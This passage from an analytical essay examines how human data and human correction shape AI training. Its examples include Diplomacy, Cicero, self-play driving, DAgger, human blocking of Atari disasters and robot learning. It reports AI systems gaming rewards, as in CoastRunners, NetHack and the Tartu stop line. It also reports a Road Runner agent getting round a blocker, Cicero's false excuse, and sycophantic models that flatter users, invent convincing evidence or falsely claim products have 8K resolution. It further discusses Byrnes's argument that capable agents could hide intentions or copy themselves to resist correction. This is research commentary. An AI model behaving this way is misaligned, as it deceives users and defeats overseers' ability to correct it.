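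Diplodocus found these strategies despite learning from human examples, partly because its penalty for departing from human play is small. Suppose people would choose a plan once in 1,000 times. A policy that always chooses it incurs a penalty of $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9, times $\lambda$. After the opening turn, Diplodocus chooses its own moves with $\lambda = 0.0001$, so the plan needs to raise its expected score by only 0.0007, where 1 is a complete win. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the highest weight it uses to model other players, the plan would have to gain 0.69, which hardly any plan could. A small penalty can therefore settle which conventions a program follows without preventing it from playing moves that people rarely choose, while a large one discourages unusual moves even when they are good, much like a judge who marks down whatever looks odd.

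In every case that Zijlstra describes, the designers supplied the program with human data. These cases show that programs given human examples can still play unconventionally, as AlphaGo did with its shoulder hit, but they don't show that removing human examples leads to better strategies.

### Cicero and the full game

In the full game of Diplomacy, players negotiate in private before each turn. A program that learned only by self-play could invent a code that works perfectly with its copies, but we wouldn't expect that code to be English. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, built Cicero from a language model and records of 125,261 online games, about 40,000 of which included messages. One part of the program plans moves, using self-play with a penalty for straying from human behaviour. The language model then writes messages consistent with the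 plan, and filters discard those that make no sense, contradict the plan or would give away too much.

Cicero played 40 games in an online Diplomacy league in 2022. Its average score was 25.8 percent, against 12.4 percent for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top tenth of participants who played more than one game. The opponents had not been told that a program was playing, and nobody identified it during play, so they treated it as they would a person.

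Zijlstra, who helped to develop Cicero, noticed that it sometimes went silent. Its messages had to match its plans, and a filter rejected any that would hurt its chances. When it planned to attack someone, the filter rejected every honest message it could write, so it sent nothing. On the next turn it often apologised for not having seen the other player's message in time, a false excuse that usually worked. Cicero needed examples from human games to negotiate at all, and Zijlstra thinks it also picked up this excuse from them, because people often write such things after a silence.

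### Driving without human examples

Driving combines the two problems, since a car has to avoid accidents and behave as other drivers expect. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving policy trained in a simulator called Gigaflow without records of human driving. A single network controlled every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian, with up to 150 on a map. Together they covered 1.6 billion kilometres in less than ten days, or about 9,500 years of driving.

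To make the traffic varied, the researchers gave each simulated driver its own mixture of rewards. Some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few were willing to drive against the traffic. A driver could not see the others' mixtures, so the network had to handle all of these driving styles. This resembles the training with varied partners that worked in Overcooked, but on a far larger scale.

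The resulting policy beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks, and in simulation it averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. On one of the benchmarks, Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenarios taken from real traffic. The researchers examined each collision and judged that the policy could have avoided only five. No people took part in any of these tests. In Waymax and in nuPlan, another of the benchmarks, the other cars followed a simple rule for keeping a safe distance, even where their routes came from real drivers.

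Gigaflow's reward also supplied some human conventions. It covered reaching the destination, avoiding collisions, staying centred in the lane and aligned with it, stopping at red lights and stop signs, and limiting acceleration and jerk. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call this reward minimalistic. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, count nine individually tuned terms and consider such tuning laborious and brittle. These terms settle many of the questions that self-play leaves open. A policy that earns reward for following its lane doesn't have to work out which side of the road people use, because the map already shows it. This may be why the same policy could handle nuPlan, which includes both left-hand and right-hand traffic.

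An attempt to build a similar system in Estonia used a less complete reward, which the policy sometimes exploited. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies on a detailed map of Tartu, where they hope to run a real car. The reward included a penalty for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line on the map covered only the lane entering the junction, so the policy sometimes swung into the oncoming lane and drove round it. This reward hacking accounted for about 16 percent of the 110 red-light violations they inspected. Most of the rest occurred because their definition of running a red light differed from the benchmark's.

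The policy also often broke the human rule for giving way, though less visibly. The researchers set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road marked with a yield line. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 percent of cases. When the researchers hid the yield lines from the policy, the car that yielded changed in only one case. Copies of the policy had found some other way to decide who goes first, which worked well among themselves, but a person on the main road would expect the car on the side road to wait.

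The policy had no reward for yielding at these lines, so this failure is what we would expect from the example of the two drivers. It also shows why counting collisions among copies can be misleading. Sisask and colleagues suggest a more careful reward for traffic lights, but they have not found a general way to define whether a car has yielded, so they suggest learning that from human driving. Their networks were about a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's and had far less practice. Some of the other faults may disappear with more training, but more practice against copies would not by itself teach the policy which car people expect to wait.

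### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues tested how much human driving data is needed to fix such problems. Their deliberately simple reward gave only +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. They point out that a car trained on such a reward could learn to reach its destination in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. They trained an anchor policy on recorded human driving, froze it, and trained a new policy by self-play with a penalty for diverging from the anchor, $D(\text{anchor}\,\|\,\text{policy})$, at a weight of 0.075. Each policy had about 63 years of simulated practice.

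They then had the policy control one car in each of 10,000 nine-second scenes recorded by Waymo, while everyone else on the road moved as they had in real life. The comparison included SMART, which learned by imitating 52 days of human driving. A collision is "at fault" if the controlled car caused it.

| Training | Human driving imitated | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal without either |
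|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions to a third of the rate for pure self-play. The remaining collisions were also much less severe. With pure self-play, 23 percent of at-fault collisions involved a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour, above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially. The figure was 2 percent for the anchored policy that Cornelisse and colleagues analysed for severity. The anchored cars were slower, taking an average of 64 steps to finish a scene, compared with 38 for the unanchored cars. They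 left larger gaps and gave way at junctions, while the unanchored cars tended to squeeze through.

However, cars with the 30-minute anchor left the road more than twice as often. This offset the gain, so the two policies are practically equal in the last column. Most people would accept a few more cars going over the kerb in exchange for fewer and gentler crashes, but the +1 and −1 in the reward don't reflect that judgement about what matters.

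The anchor, trained on 30 minutes of data, reached the goal without colliding or leaving the road in only 37 percent of scenes when it drove alone. The policy that trained with it did so in 97 percent, so most of the driving skill came from self-play, and the anchor mainly influenced the style. The policy also outperformed its anchor in the simple example, where it kept right more than 99 percent of the time and the anchor did so 90 percent of the time.

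Replayed traffic is a limited test of whether a car can coordinate with people, because recorded drivers cannot react. If the controlled car pulls out in front of a recorded car, the recorded car keeps going, whereas a real driver would probably brake. An aggressive car may therefore crash more often in this test than it would on a road. The test also can't detect whether a car would confuse people. In the 200 hardest scenes, the anchored policies' at-fault rate rose to between 2.1 and 2.8 percent, although some of those collisions were almost impossible to avoid. Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how far these results would apply to real roads.

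The figure of thirty minutes also understates the human contribution. Training used up to 50,000 scenes, and each took its roads, starting positions and destinations from Waymo's records of real traffic. Both policies trained on these scenes, so the comparison is still fair, but the unanchored baseline also relied on human data, even though it had no human driving to imitate.

### Two ways to supply a convention

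Developers are still pursuing both approaches. *SPACeR* (2025) anchors self-play to a large model of human driving, which takes more computation to run than the small anchor used by Cornelisse and colleagues. *SHRED* (2026) uses no human trajectories and trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together, but its designers wrote separate rewards, movement rules and ways of choosing destinations for each. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends self-play to policies that drive from camera images, and reports that what they learn in simulation transfers to real-world images after light adjustment. Better cameras and more practice don't determine which conventions a policy should follow, so these systems also need that information from another source.

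Nine reward terms written by designers and half an hour of recorded human driving can serve much the same purpose. Both give the system information from people about how they drive, which it could not learn by driving with copies of itself. A designer who adds a penalty for running a red light passes on a human rule, as does a recorded driver who stops at one.

Reward terms and recorded driving fail in different ways, and in practice this matters more than whether a system counts as free of human data. Engineers can read, debate and change a reward term, but it covers only what they thought of and could define, as when the policy in Tartu found the gap beside the stop line. Recorded driving can convey habits that nobody has managed to define, such as how to give way. But it also conveys the drivers' faults and local customs, and a policy anchored to American traffic might need another half-hour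 of recordings before it drove in Tartu.

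## The argument that human correction prevents bad habits

Most people watching the driving policy in Tartu swerve round the stop line at a red light would have known at once that this was wrong, even if they had never thought to write a rule against it. The case for keeping people in training relies on this ability to recognise mistakes that nobody predicted. It has four premises:

1. Any reward that designers can write down leaves out things people care about.
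2. A strong learner finds what the reward leaves out and exploits it.
3. People notice some of these errors when they see them.
4. Correcting the errors during training removes them before they become settled habits.

If all four hold, a system that people correct while it learns will pick up fewer bad habits than one that learns from a stated reward alone. This is compatible with Silver and Sutton's claim that human judgement blocks good strategies, since a person who can stop a bad strategy can also stop a good one. Whether correction helps or hurts depends largely on how the training method uses it.

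### What rewards leave out

CoastRunners is a video game in which boats race round a course and players earn extra points for hitting targets along the way. In a 2016 blog post that Dharna and colleagues quote, Clark and Amodei describe an agent that OpenAI trained to maximise the score, on the assumption that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and keep hitting three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored 20 percent more on average than human players.

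Mikayel Samvelyan gives a newer firsthand account of the same kind of failure. Samvelyan's team built small StarCraft II battles in which a separate learning agent controls each soldier. To help the agents learn, the team rewarded them for damaging the enemy's health or shields. Some enemies' shields recover over time, so the agents learned to let the shields recover and then attack again instead of finishing the enemy off.

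The designers rewarded damage as a proxy for winning battles. Suppose an enemy has 100 points of health and a 50-point shield. Killing it immediately earns 150 points, but letting the shield recover fully ten times before the kill earns $100 + 11 \times 50 = 650$. Once somebody notices the problem, it is easy to fix. If the reward also fell by one point for every point of shield that recovered, each kill would earn 150 points however long it took.

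A better learner can find flaws in a reward that weaker learners missed. In the dungeon game NetHack, one standard test is to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. Dharna and colleagues recount how Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent that succeeded 40 percent of the time without leaving the first level. Earlier methods had often failed. The agent hunted for a monster called the yellow mold and ate it, which causes hallucinations in which every monster's appearance changes at each step. Eventually a monster looked like the Oracle, and the program that assigned the reward counted this as success. Klissarov and colleagues suspect that their agent found the trick because it explored more deeply than earlier agents.

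These examples support the first two premises. But they come from a collection of surprising failures, so we can't use them to estimate how often rewards fail. In Go and chess, the reward for winning leaves out very little of what most players want from a game.

### What people notice, and when

Researchers who check only reward totals can miss a failure. Jakob Foerster, who worked on the same StarCraft II battles, recalls an earlier experiment without the reward for damage. The scores kept rising, so the team believed the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area where the training software controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought the battle for them.

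Watching a system is not always enough to catch a bad habit either. In a 2002 experiment that Dharna and colleagues also describe, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its signal was unstable. The circuit was acting as a radio receiver, amplifying signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. Only someone with the right instrument and a reason to use it would have caught this. A system can also learn behaviour that misleads the people who rate it.

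An early bad habit can prevent a system from learning anything better, which is one reason to correct it during training. In Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building things, players make a crafting table first and use it to make tools. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that their agent exploited a glitch that briefly displays an item the player hasn't made. The agent was rewarded for the displayed table but couldn't use it, so it never learned to make even a wooden pickaxe. Another version, which had imitated only the first few minutes of human games, did not develop this habit. The researchers suggest that it had a stronger tendency to craft things properly. In this case, well-chosen human examples prevented the habit without anyone correcting the agent during training.

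### Asking an expert about the learner's own mistakes

Even a system that only imitates people benefits from correction. Suppose a network learns to steer by copying recordings of a good driver, who mostly keeps the car in the middle of its lane. If the network makes a small error and drifts towards the kerb, it reaches a situation the recordings do not cover, so it is likely to make another error.

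Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, analyse how quickly such errors can build up. Let $\epsilon$ be the chance of a mistake at each step in the situations the expert encounters, and let $T$ be the number of steps in the task. In the worst case, one mistake leads to another at every later step. A first mistake at step 1 therefore causes $T$ mistakes in total, a first mistake at step 2 causes $T - 1$, and so on. The expected number of mistakes is at most

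$$\epsilon\,(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1) = \frac{\epsilon\,T(T+1)}{2} \le \epsilon\,T^2$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the sum is about 5 mistakes in 100 steps and about 20 in 200, so doubling the length of the task quadruples the number of mistakes.

Their solution, called DAgger, lets the learner take control and asks the expert what to do in the situations that the learner reaches. The expert might, for example, show how to steer back from the kerb. DAgger adds these answers to all the earlier data, retrains the learner on the whole collection, and repeats the process. Ross and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds and data, the extra cost compared with the expert is at most about

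$$u\,T\,\epsilon$$

plus a constant. Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If $u = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, this term is 0.2 for 100 steps and 0.4 for 200. It grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of its square. In tests on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., DAgger did better than earlier methods.

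The improvement depends on whether mistakes are recoverable. An expert can bring a drifting car back to the middle of the lane within a few steps, so $u$ is small. If the car has gone over a cliff, no expert can recover it, so $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the guarantee is no better than that of plain imitation.

DAgger also keeps the expert's behaviour as its target. It teaches the learner how the expert would recover from a mistake, but does not reward it for finding a faster route than the expert's.

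### Continuing to collect ratings

A reward model can fail in the same way as an imitator, because training takes the policy into situations that people have not yet rated. Christiano and colleagues needed only 15 minutes to five hours of human time for most of their tasks, and people compared clips covering less than 1 percent of what the agents did. But when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start and then froze the reward model, an agent playing Pong, a table-tennis video game, learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. Agents that received new comparisons throughout training did not have this problem.

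The likely reason is that a beginner at Pong misses most balls. Early clips show many lost points and few winning shots, so they teach the reward model much more about defence than about attack. Once the agent can return every ball, people need to compare clips of its new behaviour so that the reward model can learn what the agent should do next. People only rate the clips and never control the game, but their ratings still correct the reward model where its predictions had little data behind them.

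Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, combined human preference comparisons with expert demonstrations. Without using the game's own score as a reward, their system beat one trained only to imitate the demonstrations in seven of nine Atari games. It outperformed people in two, even though it learned from human judgement. They also found that agents sometimes exploited errors in the learned reward.

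### Blocking disasters

Ratings arrive after the system has acted, which is too late if a single action can do serious harm. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether a person could prevent every disaster while an agent learned. For the first four and a half hours of training, someone watched each frame of a slowed-down Atari game. If the agent was about to cause a disaster, the person blocked the action and substituted a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. A second network, the blocker, learned to imitate these decisions and then replaced the person for the rest of training.

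The researchers chose one type of disaster for each game. In Pong, it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was shooting the agent's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it was losing a life on the first level. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 disasters in each game.

Blocking prevented all disasters in Pong and Space Invaders, and the agents scored well. The Pong blocker also stopped an agent that the researchers had trained to seek out the forbidden area. In Road Runner, blocking cut the death rate fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but did not eliminate deaths.

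A learner can find a way around a correction, as an agent did in the game Road Runner. Agents in this game often learn to die on purpose at a particular moment so that they repeat part of the first level, where they score more easily than on the second. An early version of the blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It waited for the coyote in the top right corner of the screen, a scene that differed from the blocker's training examples. Because the deaths happened only in a video game, Saunders and colleagues could learn from the failure. They spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the blocker's training data and retrained it, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

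Penalties alone did worse than blocking. In all three games, agents that were penalized for disasters but not blocked from causing them never stopped causing them. In Pong, this happened because an agent that had learned to avoid the forbidden area stopped receiving the penalty, and further training gradually erased what it had learned. Even after the agent mastered the game, its probability of taking the forbidden action varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

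For a system that keeps learning, this counts against the fourth premise, that correction removes errors before they become settled. The blocked Pong agent still attempted a disaster about once in every 100 games, so the blocker had to keep stopping it. The attempts persisted because the agent was still learning. When the researchers switched learning off, attempts fell to about three in every 1,000 games, and to zero if the agent also always chose its most probable action. Removing the blocker would therefore bring disasters back if training continued, but an agent that had stopped learning might be safe without it.

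Human labour is the other difficulty. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time that a person must spend as

$$C = t \times \rho \times N$$

where $t$ is the time needed to judge one frame, $N$ is the number of disasters the blocker needs as examples, and $\rho$ is the number of frames a person must watch for each disaster. In Pong, the figures were 0.8 seconds, 120 disasters and 166 frames, which comes to about four hours. But the agent soon learned to avoid the forbidden area, and $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. Starting with an agent that already behaved this well would have taken 110 days of watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, a harder game in which an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the dangerous ledges, they estimate at least a year. The safer a system already is, the longer people must watch it to collect examples of its remaining errors.

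The team also made the person's job easy by choosing only disasters that an unskilled player could avert at the last moment. Many errors have to be caught much earlier. A Pong player who is about to lose a point often can't save it, because the decisive mistake came hundreds of frames before. Recognising that mistake takes the kind of foresight that even Go professionals lacked when they saw AlphaGo's shoulder hit.

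Blocking can also rule out good strategies. In Space Invaders, a player can shoot a narrow slit through a barrier and attack from behind it, which the ban on hitting barriers would prevent. Saunders and colleagues report that their agent didn't seem to use this tactic anyway, so the ban did not lower its score, though it might have lowered a stronger learner's.

### Robots that learn from takeovers

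Robotics provides the best evidence that correction helps a system learn and still allows it to improve on its teachers. Luo and colleagues' robots learned to assemble electronics, furniture and car parts by practising while operators corrected them. A comparison system used DAgger-style imitation, with the same number of practice attempts and, on most tasks, a similar number of corrections. The table gives results for four of the tasks and the average across all tasks.

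| Task | Training time | Success, imitation | Success, trial and error with corrections | Time per attempt, imitation | Time per attempt, trial and error with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 2 hours | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 hours | 79% | 100% | 16.1 s | 13.6 s |
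| Fitting a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |
| Average for all tasks | Mostly 1–2.5 hours | 49.7% | 100% | 9.6 s | 5.4 s |

To find out whether corrections mattered, Luo and colleagues removed them on three tasks and supplied 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 to 30. Success fell to 48 percent on the memory card task and to zero on the dashboard task. It stayed at 100 percent for flipping an object in a pan, a quick movement that an operator can hardly interrupt usefully. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, the robot failed at all three tasks. Longer training might have helped, but time on a real robot is expensive.

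The robots needed less correction as they learned, and on nearly all tasks the operators eventually stopped intervening, whereas the Pong agent still needed someone to stop it. The robots also learned to recover from problems. When the researchers forced a gripper open mid-task, the robot picked the part up again and carried on.

The robots could improve on their operators because the policy can replace a correction with a better movement instead of treating it as the right answer. A second network, the critic, uses both the operator's movements and the robot's own attempts to learn how much reward each action leads to. The reward comes from a classifier that detects from camera images whether the robot has finished the task, so an operator's movement gets credit only if it helps the robot succeed.

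The method also discounts later rewards, so finishing sooner is worth more. Suppose a robot makes ten decisions per second and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1 percent. Success after 9.6 seconds is then worth $0.99^{96} \approx 0.38$, while success after 5.4 seconds is worth $0.99^{54} \approx 0.58$. Training by imitation does not reward a robot for going faster than its teacher.

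Luo and colleagues call the robots' speed superhuman on almost all tasks. But the table compares the robots' times with those of a system that imitates human operators, who worked through a desktop controller. A person using their own hands might well insert a memory card faster than the robot.

Human data can help or hinder training, depending on how a method uses it. Luo and colleagues also tested a method that pulls the policy towards human demonstrations throughout training. It averaged 33 percent on the same three tasks, about as poor as imitation. They also found that robots improved faster when operators made specific corrections and otherwise left them to explore. If an operator repeatedly takes over for a long time and completes the task, the critic can overestimate how good the robot's position was before the takeover, which makes training unstable.

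Newer systems keep the same combination. *ReF-HIL*, from September 2026, uses corrections to shape the critic's estimates for actions close to the operator's. Its five real-world tasks include precision assembly and handling objects that change shape, and the final tests run without human help. Other researchers have applied human takeovers to large robot models that work from camera images and written instructions. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticises this line of work for making reinforcement learning handle a whole task at once and for not explicitly preparing robots for visual changes.

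These robots work in conditions that make correction easier. Each attempt lasts seconds, the operator can see most mistakes as they happen, and someone can put the parts back and start again. We can't infer from these results how well correction would work for an AI tutor or business adviser whose mistakes take months to appear.

### Adjusting the reward after something goes wrong

Silver and Sutton accept that a stated reward can be wrong, but they propose to correct the reward itself instead of having people judge each action. For their fitness assistant, the simplest such reward is a weighted sum of measurements such as steps and sleep:

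$$R_w = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

The assistant learns to maximise $R_w$, while the user's feedback gradually changes the weights $w$. Suppose the assistant starts with nearly all the weight on steps and urges the user to walk at midnight. The user complains of exhaustion, the weight on sleep goes up, and the advice changes. The user doesn't have to approve each recommendation, so the assistant can still try unusual ones.

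Silver and Sutton apply the idea to a thought experiment in which an AI system with the goal of making paperclips uses up the whole Earth. Under their proposal, signs of human concern would change the reward before this happened. They compare this to how people set goals for each other and revise them when someone exploits a loophole. They also write that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and acknowledge that people have fewer chances to intervene when systems act on their own for long periods.

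Steven Byrnes argues in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that this kind of repair works only up to a point. Researchers already train an agent, watch what it does, switch it off if it misbehaves, change the reward or the environment, and try again. Byrnes calls this "the usual agent debugging loop" and expects it to keep working for a while. For the boat race, he suggests rewarding progress round the course or removing the targets.

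OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiments, which Dharna and colleagues describe, are a good example of this process. At first, the hiders picked up a wall and kept running with it across an endless playing area. The researchers enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it. The agents then developed strategies closer to what the researchers wanted, such as blocking doorways with boxes, but later they exploited errors in the simulated physics. The seekers rode on boxes, and the hiders pushed ramps out through the walls. The researchers could see these tricks, and none of them did lasting harm.

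Byrnes argues that the process fails once a system can plan well enough to take its programmers into account. If the programmers are likely to switch it off or change its goal, a skilled planner will prepare for that, just as a person who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. It might hide its intentions or copy itself to another computer. It would be too late to correct the reward after such a plan had succeeded. There might be earlier warnings, such as a failed attempt at deception, but Byrnes expects developers to train away the visible behaviour and believe they have solved the problem.

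His other main objection is that changing the weights doesn't help if every available reward is dangerous. A system rewarded for the user's steps could attach the step counter to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for sleep could drug the user. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward gives the system a reason to pressure the user into reporting satisfaction. Byrnes compares the set of possible weights to a "100-dimensional snake pit", where a clever way of choosing between the options doesn't help.

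### Which mistakes people can still correct

Byrnes is right that this kind of repair depends on mistakes being visible and reversible, and the experiments on correction support him. The number $u$ in DAgger's guarantee measures how much harm a mistake does when an expert takes over afterwards, and the guarantee loses its advantage when nobody can recover from the mistake. Saunders and colleagues repaired their Road Runner blocker after watching it fail, which would have been too late if the deaths had been real. Adjusting the reward has the same limits, and it also depends on users recognising harm. In the tutoring example, a learner could be delighted with the showy language course for months before discovering that it had taught them little.

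His prediction that capable systems will resist correction goes beyond what these experiments show. The boat, the StarCraft soldiers and the Road Runner agent had no plans about the people training them. The Road Runner agent got past the blocker through trial and error, without needing to understand what the blocker was for. To resist correction deliberately, a system would need a goal that correction threatens, knowledge of how people might intervene, and the means to stop them. Today's game agents are poor evidence about such a system, whether they behave well or badly. However, Silver and Sutton want agents that pursue goals for years, understand their surroundings and act in the world on their own. Such agents would come much closer to meeting these conditions.

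The snake-pit argument is less convincing for systems with limited powers. A fitness assistant that can only send messages can't drug anyone or move a step counter, and imperfect weights may be good enough for choosing between ordinary exercise plans. Byrnes is writing about far more powerful systems, and designers would have to restrict what those systems can do for this reply to apply. Those restrictions would also rule out some of the strategies Silver and Sutton hope such systems will discover.

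Silver and Sutton offer a sensible way to correct an assistant that exhausts its user, but they do not explain how to keep the user's feedback reliable once the system can influence it. They also do not say how much damage a system could do before anyone complains. A week's delay might leave a fitness assistant's user tired, but a system that runs a chemical plant could cause an explosion in that time, and changing its reward afterward would not undo the damage.

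## Judging plans in advance or judging results afterwards

A chatbot can make its users' feedback unreliable without planning against them, by learning that people rate an answer more highly when it agrees with them. Researchers call this sycophancy, meaning behaviour that wins approval in unwanted ways, such as flattering a user or giving up a correct answer when the user objects. Raters encourage it when they approve of bad answers, often because they can't yet see the consequences.

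Researchers have proposed two opposite remedies. One is to show raters the consequences of an action before they judge it. The other is to reward each step according to a forecast of its results and leave later consequences out of the reward, so that a system gains nothing by making those consequences look good.

### Errors that raters teach

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. After an assistant answered a question, the researchers replied that they didn't think the answer was right and asked whether it was sure. One model, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. In another test, accuracy fell by up to 27 percent when the user suggested a wrong answer but said they were unsure of it. The assistants also praised an argument more if the user claimed to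 like it.

To see whether ratings encourage this, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of people's preferences. Truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Even a small effect can matter in training, because a policy trained to maximise the reward would pick the more agreeable answer whenever two answers were otherwise equal.

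For 266 common misconceptions, they also compared persuasive answers that agreed with the user to answers that corrected the mistake. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored agreement above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above agreement, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored agreement higher 45 percent of the time. Human raters, who could not look anything up, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The agreeing answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked each one as the best of 4,096 attempts.

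Ratings are not the only cause of sycophancy. Some forms of it increased while Claude 2 went through reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 saved versions of models from five families. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, rarely dropped an answer when the user objected. Every version with further training did so to some extent, and when the objection named an alternative, most of them gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Further training usually begins with imitating sample answers, so this finding does not separate the effect of ratings from that of examples.

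Batzner, Stocker and colleagues point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) that sycophancy research does not test how people perceive the answers. Some of what researchers count as sycophancy may not strike users as flattery.

Users noticed when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it after three days. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the changes weakened its primary reward signal. OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term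 feedback".

A thumbs-up comes from a real user, but usually right after the reply, before the user has acted on it, so it is closer to advance approval than to an outcome reward. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some of OpenAI's testers had felt that a new version of its model was slightly "off", but the company launched it because users in trials had rated it favourably. The testers had noticed something that the ratings had not shown.

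### Do ratings make mistakes harder to spot?

Flattery is fairly easy to recognise once somebody looks for it, but training on ratings might also teach a model to make wrong answers more convincing, which would be harder to detect. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge a model's answers before and after such training. Readers had three minutes to check an answer about a long passage, and programming students had ten minutes to check a program.

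| Task | Reward in training | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Mistaken judgements, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions | Model of people's verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Reading questions | Model of general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

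The answers hardly became more accurate. The trained model invented more believable evidence and made more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed all the tests the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for actually being correct, its accuracy improved and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

These numbers may be unreliable. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. They corrected and reran one experiment and found no evidence for the original conclusion. They have not shown that the other results would disappear, and they accept that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead. The GPT-4o update is better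 evidence than the original study that ratings can reward the wrong thing. It is still unclear whether ordinary training on ratings also makes errors harder to spot.

### Showing raters the consequences

If raters go wrong because they have to guess what will happen, an obvious remedy is to let them wait and see. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried this with an AI shopping assistant. A customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and there are three products to choose from. The assistant can see all the specifications, but the customer has to ask. The benefit to the customer is

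$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if they buy nothing} \\ -1 & \text{if the product lacks the feature} \\ c_{\min}/c & \text{if it has the feature} \end{cases}$$

where $c$ is the price paid and $c_{\min}$ is the lowest price of any product with the feature. Someone who pays $1,250 when a suitable television was available for $1,000 gets 0.8.

In ordinary training, the rater scores the assistant as soon as the conversation ends. In Liang and colleagues' method, the customer first decides what to buy, a simulation reveals whether the product meets the requirement, and only then does the rater give a score. The difference can be written as

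$$\text{rating at once} = E_{s \sim b(z)}[U(s,z)], \qquad \text{rating in hindsight} = E_{s \sim P}[U(s,z)]$$

Here $z$ is the customer's state of mind after the conversation, $b(z)$ is what the customer then believes about the products, and $P$ is the simulator's information about those products. An assistant can raise the first quantity by making the customer too optimistic. In the second quantity, the conversation affects what the customer buys but not what the product turns out to be.

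Trained on immediate ratings, one assistant reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average benefit to customers was −0.71. In one example, this training led an assistant to claim that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but the benefit rose to 0.18. The benefit was still 0.12 when the assistant's own, smaller model simulated the outcomes, so the simulator didn't have to be especially good. An inaccurate simulator makes mistakes, but the assistant can't increase them by talking to the customer.

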